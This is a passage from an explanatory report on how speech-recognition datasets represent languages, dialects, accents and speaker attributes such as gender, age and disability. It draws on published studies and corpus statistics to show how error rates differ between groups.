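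That said, sampling does help. The Meta team tried seven combinations of settings on a model with one billion parameters. It applied the formula twice, once to the languages within each source corpus and once to the corpora themselves, with a separate β for each. Three of the combinations show the pattern:

| Setting | CER, over 50 hours | CER, 10 to 50 hours | CER, under 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
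| No extra sampling (both β = 1) | 6.8% | 8.1% | 26.4% |
| Setting Meta chose (β = 0.25 for languages, 0.5 for corpora) | 6.5% | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Equal shares (both β = 0) | 6.3% | 6.1% | 21.1% |

Equal shares gave the best average in all three groups, but the team chose another setting because these averages again depend largely on MMS-lab, which has over 1,000 languages. On MMS-lab, the CER was 4.5% with equal shares and 6.1% with the chosen setting. But equal shares did worse on Babel and Common Voice, which have noisier recordings and more varied speakers. On Babel, the CER was 27.6% with equal shares and 25.4% with the chosen setting. Compared with no extra sampling, equal shares also raised the CER on a set of audiobooks in widely recorded languages from 3.2% to 3.9%.

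Even with equal shares, languages with less than 10 hours had more than three times the CER of the others. Adding new recordings seems to reduce errors more than equalizing the shares. The team trained its largest model with and without the new speech it had commissioned or funded, and tested both versions on held-out recordings from those collections. For languages that were new to the training data, the new speech cut the CER from 47.0% to 22.6%. For 13 languages that other corpora already included, it cut the CER from 39.5% to 11.5%, probably because the new recordings were spontaneous and often noisy, like the test recordings. These tests used a different model and different recordings from the sampling experiment, so the gains can be compared only roughly.

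Another approach is to give more weight to whichever language the model currently handles worst. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CTC-DRO* that a common training penalty grows with the length of a recording and varies with the sounds of the language, so a high penalty doesn't always mean poor recognition. They designed their method to deal with this problem, but like sampling, it adds no new voices to the dataset.

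Engineers can also start with a multilingual model and train it further on one language. The Meta team tried this for 11 languages, using 5 to 10 hours of speech for each. With its smallest model, the CER for Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany, fell from 10.4% to 2.9%. For Eloyi, it fell only from 33.5% to 32.5%. Someone working on Eloyi should probably check the recordings and transcripts before adjusting the training again.

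### The large collections in 2026

Whisper's 2022 training data was mostly English, but several large collections now concentrate on other languages. Some cover many languages, while others contain a lot of speech in only a few.

Common Voice aims to cover many languages. Its read-speech collection had 38,932 hours in 289 languages in December 2025. Its *Release live* for version 26.0, from June 2026, reports another 598 hours and four new datasets, including Khmer and Afaan Oromo. Meta's commissioned corpus covers even more languages, but has only about 10 hours for each.

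African Next Voices focuses on collecting many hours of speech in each language. Universities and other organisations in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria lead the project, with support from the Gates Foundation, and plan to collect tens of thousands of hours in up to 20 of Africa's most widely spoken languages. NaijaVoices, a Nigerian dataset, has 1,800 hours in Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, according to *AfriVoices-KE* (2026).

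| Collection | Languages | Hours | Average hours per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, read speech (December 2025) | 289 | 38,932 | 135 |
| African Next Voices (the part Meta trained on) | 13 | 7,200 | 554 |
| Omnilingual ASR Corpus (the part Meta trained on) | 348 | 3,350 | 10 |
| NaijaVoices | 3 | 1,800 | 600 |

Comparisons between collections should use the hours that are ready for training, which can be well below the total recorded. In the December 2025 release of Common Voice, volunteers had confirmed that the recording matched the sentence for 25,886 hours, about two thirds of the total. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) reports that the Bambara part of African Next Voices, from Mali, has 612 hours of original recordings but only about 423 hours in the version prepared for training.

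Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) introduced WAXAL, another large African corpus, in February. *WaxalNet* (2026) has since used it to test and adapt recognisers for spontaneous speech in 19 African languages.

In September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in under-represented languages. The coalition will mainly coordinate existing projects. A secretariat will track what each partner has promised, and the foundation may encourage partners to fill large gaps, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). The partners were still working out how to govern the coalition.

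The coalition's goal is to reach more than 3 billion people within five years. Counting people rather than languages gives priority to large languages, since one language with 100 million speakers adds more to the total than a thousand languages with 50,000 speakers each. Large languages do still need work. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* notes that even some with hundreds of millions of speakers are under-represented online. But the smallest languages could easily come last, and a separate target for the number of languages with, say, 10 hours of usable speech would show whether this is happening.

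Google is also funding Project Vaani, which covers over 100 languages of the Indian subcontinent and aims to collect more than 150,000 hours, nearly four times the size of Common Voice's read-speech collection. Vaani plans to record in every district of India, partly to capture dialects within each language. The Bambara team instead limited the range of accents to make training simpler, recording mostly in southern Mali. A table of hours by language wouldn't show this difference, but the Bambara recogniser might not work well for a speaker from northern Mali.

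## Checking the dialects and accents within a language

Dialects and accents have no widely used equivalent of the ISO codes for languages. Glottolog lists many dialects, but a collector can't use it to determine which one a particular speaker has. Each corpus therefore has its own labels, if it has any. *Right the docs* (2023), a review of the documentation of nine voice datasets, found only two that gave the distribution of speakers' accents.

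### Three definitions of accent

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues tested their documentation form on several popular datasets and found three different definitions of accented speech. Common Voice has a free-text field where speakers describe their own accent. VoxPopuli, a corpus of European Parliament speeches, defines accented speech by the speaker's country of origin. LibriSpeech defines it by how accurately a standard-English recogniser transcribed the recording.

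Speakers describing their own accent or dialect can draw on things a listener can't hear, such as where they grew up. But people who think of their own speech as normal may leave the field blank, and those who fill it in vary in how much detail they give. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025), a study of software that identifies which language a person is speaking, used an early release of Common Voice with six non-native English accents, one labeled only "African". For some languages, Common Voice also has a preset list of variants. Preset answers are easy to count, but a speaker whose variety isn't on the list has to pick a wrong one or skip the question.

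Country of origin is easy to record but is a crude guide to accent. "Belgian" covers native speakers of both Dutch and French, and a person who emigrated at the age of three may not have the accent of their country of birth. *The Accented English Speech Recognition Challenge 2020* (2021) recorded English speakers in ten countries and assumed that each country had one accent. By contrast, AfriSpeech-200, one of the datasets combined in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), has more than 100 indigenous African accents in about 200 hours of English.

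LibriSpeech's method needs no information from speakers, but it doesn't identify any accent, so a checker can't use the "clean" and "other" halves to measure how diverse the accents are. A Glaswegian with a good microphone and a Californian with a bad one could both end up in the "other" half. The split also depends on the recogniser that sorted the recordings. If it was bad at Scottish English, Scottish speakers count as accented because of its errors, and a better recogniser would sort them differently.

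### How detailed the labels should be

Broad labels can hide large differences, but narrow ones leave too few speakers in each category. The version of the Speech Accent Archive used in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* had 2,138 speakers and 200 accents, but only 68 of those accents had five or more recordings. *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) merged the 14 accent labels in the English part of Common Voice into eight, because some labels had only a few of the roughly 700 hours of speech.

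Merging dialect or accent labels does no harm if the corpus keeps the original labels, because the next user can undo it. Without them, users would have to listen to the recordings again or contact the speakers to split a broad label.

Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023), in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, collected enough background information to make regrouping possible. Their corpus, EdAcc, has almost 40 hours of video calls between people who know each other, with more than 40 self-described accents and 51 first languages. Each speaker answered questions about:

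- the languages they learned before the age of five, and any learned later
- when they started learning English
- which language they mostly use at work, with friends and with family
- everywhere they had lived for more than three years
- how they would describe their own accent in English

The questionnaire also covered age, gender, ethnic background and education. A linguist then standardized the accent descriptions, changing "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English", for example. When speakers had written something that wasn't an accent, such as "fluent", the linguist inferred a label from their languages and where they had lived.

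The public release has the original descriptions, not the tidied ones, which proved useful when the language-identification researchers later sorted EdAcc's non-native speakers into 35 categories of their own. Sanabria and colleagues don't regard any such grouping as definitive. Many of their speakers have lived in several countries, and they think it impossible to match each one to a single, clearly defined accent. They still needed groups to compare error rates, and using accent labels without treating them as definitive is probably the right approach in general.

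However, a long profile that gives a speaker's age, ethnicity, first language and everywhere they have lived may be enough to identify them, so a collector may have to publish less than they record.

### Choosing labels with speakers and linguists

A collector starting a new corpus could choose labels like this:

1. Ask speakers for facts about their background, as EdAcc does, and let them describe their variety in their own words. Keep these answers unedited.
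2. Have linguists who study the language draft a list of varieties together with speakers from several regions. The linguists will know which sounds and constructions differ, and the speakers will know which names people actually use and which they find insulting.
3. Arrange the list in levels, such as Fife within Scottish within British, so that small categories can be merged.
4. Ask two people who know the varieties well to label the same sample of recordings without seeing each other's answers, and measure how often they agree.
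5. Set a minimum number of speakers for reporting a category separately. Put smaller ones under the level above, and report how many speakers have no label.

The fourth step needs some care because two people can agree often by luck. Suppose they label 100 recordings "north" or "south", each uses "north" for 80 of them, and they agree on 84. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

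$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Although the observed agreement was 84%, the two labellers achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The boundary between north and south may be in the wrong place, or there may not be a clear one.

Beck and colleagues used a simpler version of this procedure for their call-centre test set. They chose 14 widely recognised varieties of English, asked speakers which one they spoke, and checked the answers against sample recordings. Speakers also had to be native to the region, and their families had to have lived there for at least two generations. These requirements make the labels more reliable but exclude immigrants, who also phone call centres.

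Even a careful label can name a broader group than the speakers it covers. Most of the South African speakers in that test set have Zulu as their main native language and few speak Afrikaans, while the Canadians come mainly from English-dominant regions.

Once the labels exist, a checker can calculate representation ratios and effective numbers for varieties just as for languages. The reference population is harder to find, because censuses often record language but seldom dialect. The population of each region is a usable substitute, though it will be misleading for big cities, where many people grew up elsewhere.

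### Whether pronunciation or wording causes the errors

To improve recognition of a dialect, a collector needs to know whether its pronunciation or its wording causes the errors, because read prompts capture little of its wording.

Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used interviews with 73 Black speakers from three places in the eastern United States and 42 white speakers from two places in California. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The WER was above 50%, too high for a usable transcript, for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white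 speakers'.

The team also measured how much people used African American English. In 150 snippets, they counted the dialect's pronunciation and grammar features and divided the total by the number of words. For example, "She be working late on Fridays" has one grammatical feature in six words, a density of 0.17 before counting pronunciation.

| Where the Black speakers lived | Average dialect density | Median WER |
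|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | 0.047 | 20% |

This partly explains why speakers in Rochester had error rates close to those of white Californians. Two corpora may have the same number of African American speakers but very different amounts of African American English. Labels alone wouldn't show this difference, but coding 50 snippets from each corpus would probably be enough to detect it.

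To find the cause of the gap, the team first looked at vocabulary. Google's recogniser knew at least 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that white speakers used, so unknown words weren't the problem. Next they looked at word order, using perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

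Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ words. A perplexity of 50 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words each time. With the language model GPT-2, the average perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, so the Black speakers' sentences were easier to predict. This may be partly because the Black speakers used fewer distinct words. But specific dialect constructions were harder to predict. For example, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

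Finally, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said word for word. Error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers (13% against 7% with Microsoft's recogniser, the most accurate of the five). They attributed the gap to pronunciation and rhythm, not to grammar or vocabulary.

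The identical phrases are good evidence that pronunciation alone can produce a large gap, but much weaker evidence that grammar doesn't matter, because phrases that both groups said word for word are unlikely to include constructions that only one group uses. The perplexity test is also limited because it used public language models in place of the companies' own, which weren't available.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) finds that pronunciation and grammar both matter. It examines one feature of pronunciation, consonant cluster reduction ("cold" sounds like "coal"), and one of grammar, the null copula (the missing "is" in "he a pastor"). Cluster reduction mainly caused errors in the word itself, while the null copula raised the error rate of the whole utterance. When the two occurred together,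 their effects added up but didn't amplify each other. Read prompts can therefore help with cluster reduction but not with the null copula.

The 2020 comparison also mixed race with region, since the Black and white speakers lived on opposite sides of the country. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing four ethnic groups, all from the Pacific Northwest. White speakers there reduced consonant clusters slightly more often than Black speakers did (8.75 times per speaker against 8), so this feature alone wouldn't distinguish the two groups. The study attributes the extra errors for Black speakers mostly to vowels, but the counts are tiny. One vowel feature coincided with four errors for Black speakers in Apple's output and two in Amazon's, so the vowel explanation is a hypothesis to test on a larger corpus.

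Stronger evidence about vowels comes from Appalachia, a mountainous region of the eastern United States. *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) compared speakers from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania, who read aloud a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and another standard passage. The researchers ran the recordings through DARLA, a tool that linguists use to analyse vowels, and counted errors in individual vowels instead of whole words. The error rate was higher for the Tennessee speakers, and the Southern Vowel Shift accounted for 50.2% of their errors.

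This shift changes several vowels at once. *Advances in Completely Automated Vowel Analysis for Sociophonetics* tested DARLA on Southern speakers and found that their vowel in "bet" had moved above their vowel in "bait" on a chart of tongue height, the reverse of the usual order. A recogniser trained on other accents could easily confuse the two.

The 50.2% figure isn't an estimate of the share of wrong words that the vowel shift would cause in a commercial product, because modern recognisers use the surrounding words to correct a misheard vowel. They can work out, for example, that "I bait you five dollars" should be "I bet you five dollars". A collector who wants to cover Appalachian English can still use the study, by checking that the recordings include speakers with the shift and not just people who live in Tennessee.

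Checking accents is easier when every speaker reads the same passage, because only the pronunciation differs. Each EdAcc speaker read the Speech Accent Archive's passage before their conversation. The archive's makers designed the passage to bring out differences between English accents.

### Error rates for accents of English

EdAcc is best known for a comparison with the clean part of LibriSpeech. Whisper had a WER of 19.7% on EdAcc's test set and 2.7% on LibriSpeech. A commercial recogniser did about the same (18.7% and 3.8%), but a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned did far worse on EdAcc (36.1%), despite a WER of 2.9% on LibriSpeech.

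Accent is only part of the reason for these gaps, because LibriSpeech is read speech and EdAcc is spontaneous. Beck and colleagues found that a version of Whisper had a WER of 11.0% on conversations in a general American accent, four times its error rate on American audiobooks. Comparisons within EdAcc show the effect of accent more clearly. All the recognisers did noticeably worse on Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English than on other native varieties, although the analysis included only conversations where both people spoke the same variety.

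The call-centre test set allows a cleaner comparison because speakers of all 14 accents did the same task under similar conditions. It is also newer, from 2026. These are the WERs averaged over 12 open models, along with those of the most accurate one:

| Accent | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Southern American | 8.8% | 6.4% |
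| Irish | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| Canadian | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| African American | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| South African | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| Welsh | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Mexican | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Chinese | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

A label for a whole country can hide large differences between accents. Pooling the three American accents in the table would give an average of 8.7% and hide that the rate for African American speakers was three points higher than for general American speakers. The real gap may be larger, because nearly all the African American speakers in the test set were women, and in the 2020 study the average WER was 30% for Black women and 41% for Black men.

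The exact ranking isn't very reliable, because most of the accents have only about ten speakers. It would be surprising if British English were really harder to recognise than African American English, and a few fast talkers could have caused that result. The gap between Australian and Singaporean speakers is much too large to dismiss in this way.

Averages over models can mislead too. An older version of Whisper got 33.0% of words wrong for Indian speakers, and leaving it out lowers the average error rate for those speakers from 13.9% to 12.2%. Microsoft's Phi-4 got slightly fewer words wrong for Indian speakers (9.4%) than across all 14 accents (10.0%).

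### Accents on the Open ASR Leaderboard

The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, is a public ranking of speech recognisers. Developers pay attention to it, so the accents it includes probably influence which ones they work on. In May 2026, Hugging Face added 11 test sets covering American, British, Indian, Canadian and Australian English (*Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The recordings are private so that nobody can train on them. They total 29.7 hours, of which 16.0 are American and 2.4 are Indian.

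The leaderboard shows one average for the American sets and one for all the others. It omits the score for each set to keep developers from tuning their models to a particular accent or data supplier. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the results much less useful for checking accents, because Australian and Indian speakers go into the same average even though they are near opposite ends of the table above.

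The two averages also differ in speaking style. Conversations are harder to recognise than read speech, and they make up three of the five American sets but two of the six others. A model could therefore score similarly on both averages and still be worse at non-American accents.

The Open ASR Leaderboard has since added more accents. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two of them on 6 November. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) describes another addition, which covers Hindi and Indian English with 4,888 speakers between them. That should be enough speakers to compare regions within India. Like other country labels, "Nigerian English" may be too broad, because Nigerians have hundreds of first languages, and a test set recorded mainly in Lagos might not show how well a model recognises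 speakers in Kano.

### Dialects of other languages

Most of the detailed evidence is about English, but accuracy also varies by dialect in other languages. The Irish recogniser described earlier had a WER about six points higher for Ulster speakers than for Munster speakers. Irish has no spoken standard, so a corpus of Irish can't divide its speakers into "standard" and "accented" as LibriSpeech does, and it needs a dialect label for every speaker.

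Hardly anybody grows up speaking Modern Standard Arabic, which people use for news broadcasts and formal writing. At home they speak Egyptian, Moroccan, Gulf or some other Arabic, which may differ from the standard about as much as related European languages differ from each other. A corpus of news broadcasts could contain thousands of hours of Arabic and almost none of the dialects its intended users speak to their phones.

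*Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard* (Wang, Alhmoud and Alqurishi, 2025) reports that developers increasingly try to build one recogniser for all Arabic dialects, and it ranks open models on several datasets that each mix dialects. The ranking helps in choosing a general model, but someone building a product for Morocco would still need the error rate on Moroccan speech, which an average over mixed datasets doesn't show.

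Arabic dialects are also harder to score because they have no official spelling. Two people may write the same word differently, so a recogniser can lose points for a correct transcription. This may explain part of a measured gap between a dialect and standard Arabic. Before comparing the two, a checker should have two people transcribe the same recordings and calculate the WER between their transcripts. If it's 10%, a recogniser with a WER of 15% on that dialect is more accurate than it seems.

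### Whether very large models make accent data unnecessary

Large recognisers are trained on so much audio, covering most accents, that some developers might reasonably hope to skip these checks. There is evidence that this training helps. On EdAcc, Whisper and the commercial recogniser were more consistent across accents than the smaller model. Weilinghoff (2025) ran every size of Whisper on older recordings of Nigerian and Scottish English and found that larger models made fewer errors. Whisper handled both varieties, though it was slightly less accurate on Nigerian English.

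But lower error rates for everyone don't have to mean a smaller gap between accents. The call-centre results include two families of models that come in two sizes:

| Model | Parameters | Average WER | Lowest accent | Highest accent | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 billion | 9.2% | 5.3% | 12.4% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 billion | 8.3% | 4.7% | 11.1% | 2.4 |
| Granite Speech | 2 billion | 13.3% | 6.4% | 19.1% | 3.0 |
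| Granite Speech | 8 billion | 11.9% | 6.2% | 18.8% | 3.0 |

The larger model was more accurate in both families, but the worst-served accent still had two to three times as many errors as the best-served one. Beck and colleagues likewise found that a better average didn't go with a smaller relative gap. Parakeet v3 had a lower average WER than Canary-1B (9.2% against 11.2%), but its error rate on its worst accent was 148% higher than on its best, compared with 126% for Canary-1B. (Their text gives these gaps as 48% and 26%, which doesn't match the error rates they report.)

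None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, and the benchmark didn't include commercial systems, so the largest recognisers of late 2026 may well do better. But commercial products haven't always performed more evenly across groups. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review of medical uses, cites a study of home-care patients in which Amazon's transcription service had a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients.

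A large model handles Nigerian English well because it was trained on a lot of Nigerian English or something similar, so accent data was still necessary, but somebody else supplied it. For a small language, there may be nobody else to supply it. The Irish recogniser did much worse on Ulster speakers when it was trained without Ulster recordings.

For English, whether it's worth collecting more training data now depends on the accent. Another 100 hours of Australian speech would probably help little, but 100 hours of Singaporean speech might still make a difference. Test data is harder to do without, since it's the only way to find out which accents a model handles well, and that can change from one version to the next. Between versions 2 and 3 of Whisper's large model, the average WER on the call-centre recordings fell from 16.0% to 15.0%, and the rate for Indian speakers fell from 33.0%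 to 11.9%. But the rate rose for seven of the other 13 accents, and for Mexican speakers it went from 14.3% to 18.4%. Accent may not fully explain these changes, because Whisper is very sensitive to how software cuts long recordings into pieces. Whatever the cause, a company with Mexican customers would want to know about the increase before upgrading.

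## Checking who the speakers are

Even within one dialect, a six-year-old, a university lecturer and someone recovering from a stroke speak differently. The third facet covers personal attributes such as age, gender, ethnicity, education, income and disability. Checkers usually rely on what speakers report about themselves, and many speakers don't provide this information.

### Gender and missing answers

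Men have longer vocal folds than women on average, which makes their voices lower. They also tend to have longer vocal tracts, which changes how vowels resonate. Recognisers do not consistently work better for men or for women. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test on Common Voice recordings in which some models did better for men and others for women. All of them did significantly worse for speakers who had chosen "other", though each language had only 8 to 86 of these speakers.

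Common Voice lets its volunteers state their gender but doesn't require it. In the English part of version 25.0, from March 2026, Common Voice counted 2.57 million clips from 99,724 speakers. (Version 26.0 followed in June, but the Common Voice announcement has no demographic figures.)

| Gender | Share of clips | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 43.3% | 18.6% |
| Female | 17.8% | 5.5% |
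| Transgender | 0.01% | 0.01% (11 people) |
| Non-binary | 0.02% | 0.02% (17 people) |
| Prefer not to say | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| No answer | 38.9% | 78.1% |

The speaker column adds up to about 102%, so some people must be counted in two rows. They probably recorded a few clips before filling in their profile.

Women account for 29% of the clips labelled male or female. Ignoring the blanks like this is easiest, but it assumes that people who left the question blank are like those who answered it. They recorded far fewer clips, about 13 each compared with 60 for men and 83 for women, so many of them probably tried the site once and never came back.

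A checker can avoid this assumption by calculating the lowest and highest possible values. If $w$ is the share of clips labelled female and $m$ is the share with no answer, the true share of women's clips, $W$, satisfies

$$w \le W \le w + m.$$

For English, that gives a range of about 18% to 57%. The table therefore doesn't strictly prove that men recorded more clips than women. But to match men, women would have to have recorded 83% of the unlabelled clips, which is hard to believe given that they recorded 29% of the labelled ones. For speakers instead of clips, the range is 5.5% to 84%, which is too wide to be useful.

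When fewer clips lack a gender label, a checker can tell whether the speakers are balanced by gender. For Catalan, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* gives 52% of clips as male, 20% as female and 27% as undefined. Even if women recorded every undefined clip, their share would be only 47%. Without the undefined clips, the split is almost the same as in English (28% female), but for Catalan a checker can be sure there is an imbalance.

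### Age

Children's voices are higher than adults', and young children also pronounce many words differently. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* gives the examples "ephelant" for "elephant", "tup" for "cup" and "nana" for "banana". In old age, speech often slows down and the voice may become hoarse or shaky. These gradual changes cause trouble for banks that identify customers by voice. Lin and colleagues note that such systems get less accurate over time after a customer registers, and can lock people out of their accounts.

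Common Voice records age in ten-year bands. These are the English figures from version 25.0:

| Age | Share of all clips | Share of clips with an age | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 5.9% | 9.1% | 3,237 |
| Twenties | 24.9% | 38.6% | 11,493 |
| Thirties | 13.9% | 21.6% | 5,348 |
| Forties | 9.3% | 14.5% | 2,631 |
| Fifties | 5.2% | 8.1% | 1,584 |
| Sixties | 4.4% | 6.9% | 910 |
| Seventy and over | 0.8% | 1.2% | 431 |
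| No answer | 35.7% | – | 76,628 |

If a tenth of the intended users were 70 or over, this group's representation ratio would be about 0.12, counting only clips labelled with the speaker's age. The ratio for people in their sixties is higher, but they recorded about 125 clips each, more than twice as many as people in their twenties, so their share of the clips makes the corpus look more varied than it is.

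The bands also leave out children under 13, and they group a 13-year-old whose voice hasn't broken with 19-year-olds. It's better to ask for age in years and group the answers later. The groups can then be narrow in childhood, when speech changes fast, and wider in adulthood.

### Whether more data closes the gap for children

Patel and colleagues' Dutch recogniser, trained only on adult speech, did far worse on children's. A project that ended in 2026 shows how far training on children's speech can reduce such errors. With support from the Gates Foundation, DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions, gathered existing recordings of English-speaking children. The project's main addition was 253 hours of transcripts, including 164 hours of phonetic transcripts, which record the sounds a child made instead of the words the child meant.

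DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* describes the competition that followed, which had 828 participants. DrivenData then retrained the winning approaches on more data, including recordings too sensitive to share with the competitors, and released two models. It trained the word model on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children.

Before the competition, in June 2025, DrivenData tested Whisper and KidWhisper on three sets of preschool recordings. The word error rate (WER) for children under six ranged from 40% to 76%, compared with 6% to 7% for leading recognisers on adult speech. These are the results for the new models and, for comparison, PhoneticXeus, another open model. The phone error rate is like the WER but counts speech sounds instead of words.

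| Age | Word error rate, new model | Phone error rate, PhoneticXeus | Phone error rate, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% | 66% | 36% |
| 5–7 | 11% | 52% | 32% |
| 8–11 | 10% | 44% | 21% |
| 12 and over | 5% | 42% | 16% |
| Unknown | 18% | 49% | 29% |

The new model makes far fewer phone errors than PhoneticXeus for every age group, but its error rate is still much higher for the youngest children than for the oldest. The youngest group's rate was 1.6 times the oldest group's with PhoneticXeus and is 2.3 times with the new model, although the gap shrank slightly, from 24 to 20 percentage points.

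The table doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because PhoneticXeus and the new model differ in other ways too. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, by Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, describes a better test by the winner, Kotaro Watanabe. He tested one recogniser, Parakeet v3, before and after training it on the competition's recordings. Its WER fell from 32.0% to 23.5% overall, but only from 56.8% to 56.1% in noisy classrooms.

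Watanabe also trained a different recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, on the children's speech. Its WER was 19.8% overall and 49.7% in noisy classrooms. Some of the winners' advantage over older models therefore came from starting with a better recogniser, not from the children's data.

Comparisons between ages also need some caution, because the age groups differ in what the children were recorded doing. Many of the recordings of children aged 12 and over are of isolated speech sounds, on which Whisper does badly. DrivenData's figures also don't show whether three-year-olds remain so far behind because the training data contains too little of their speech or because their speech is harder to recognise. Flasterstein and colleagues think that collecting or transcribing more speech from younger children is probably the most direct way to improve. Computing power doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the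 best entries cost an estimated $50 to $250 to train.

Children also differ from one another in more than age. The Learning Agency's *How speech recognition systems struggle with childrens voices* reports a 2023 experiment by Jain and colleagues, who measured Whisper's WER on several groups speaking English before and after fine-tuning:

| Speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| British children | 74% | 3% |
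| Italian children | 35% | 4% |
| German children | 78% | 31% |
| Chinese children | 29% | 14% |
| Adults reading audiobooks | 5% | 4% |

The British result is so good that the training data probably included very similar recordings. For German children, the model still got nearly a third of the words wrong, so a corpus described only as "children's English" could easily leave these children out. The fine-tuning didn't make the model worse for adults.

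KidWhisper, a similar case, is a version of Whisper trained on My Science Tutor, a corpus of American schoolchildren's speech. *Kid-Whisper* reports a WER of 9.11% on that corpus, down from 13.93% in earlier work. But KidWhisper was one of the two models that did so badly on preschoolers, so good results on one group of children are weak evidence about another.

### Disability and speech impairment

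Many disabilities have no effect on speech, so a single yes-or-no question about disability is of little use. The conditions that do affect speech change it in different ways. Dysarthria, weakness or poor control of the speech muscles, slurs speech. Dysphonia makes the voice hoarse or breathy. People who stutter may repeat sounds or get stuck on them. Aphasia, which often follows a stroke, makes it hard to find words, so it changes the wording as well as the sound.

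A collector can ask speakers which condition affects their speech and how often strangers have trouble understanding them. The second question matters because one person may be much harder to understand than another with the same diagnosis, and some people have no diagnosis. Common Voice has no field for either answer. Collectors also tend to miss people who tire quickly when they talk or who have learned to avoid voice technology.

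*Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* tested Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and systems based on LibriSpeech on children with several conditions, including dysarthria, stuttering, cerebral palsy and hearing loss. All of them made substantial errors. The study used three measures in addition to WER. If $H$ is the number of words the recogniser got right, $N$ the number in the correct transcript and $P$ the number in its output, two of them are

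$$\text{match error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{H + S + D + I} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{word information preserved} = \frac{H}{N} \times \frac{H}{P}.$$

The third, word information lost, is one minus word information preserved.

These measures are helpful for speakers who say only a word or two at a time. In the children's competition, one child said "firetruck" and the recogniser produced "why do not you wear". That is one substitution and four insertions for a single word, so the WER is 500%. The match error rate is 100% and the word information preserved is zero, which seems a fairer description of a completely wrong output. An average of WER over recordings would depend heavily on a few failures like this one.

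Fine-tuning seems to help with impaired speech, as it does with children's. *The Sound of Syntax* (2025) tested how well language models that accept audio perform tasks from speech-language pathology, the field that diagnoses and treats speech disorders. Fine-tuning the models on recordings from this field improved results by over 30%. Prompting a model to reason step by step sometimes made its results worse, particularly when it had to choose among many similar categories.

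The models also did better on male speakers. One possible reason is that stuttering and several other speech disorders are more common in boys, so collections of impaired speech may include more of them. A corpus can include plenty of impaired speech but too little of it from women and girls. The 30% improvement is also an overall figure, so it doesn't show which conditions benefited. Someone planning a corpus for people with dysarthria would need the result for dysarthria before deciding how much to record.

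Some failures don't appear in error rates. Voice assistants often treat a long pause as the end of what a speaker is saying. Lin and colleagues point out that this cuts off people who pause for cognitive reasons, even if the recogniser would have transcribed every word correctly. Most corpora can't reveal the problem because their recordings are already cut into complete clips. A collector who wants to test for it should keep some full recordings with the pauses left in.

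### Ethnicity

Ethnicity affects speech mainly because people learn to talk from their families and neighbours. Its effect isn't fixed, so a label for ethnicity can't replace one for language variety. But without an ethnicity label, a company can't find out whether its product works worse for an ethnic group, whatever the reason.

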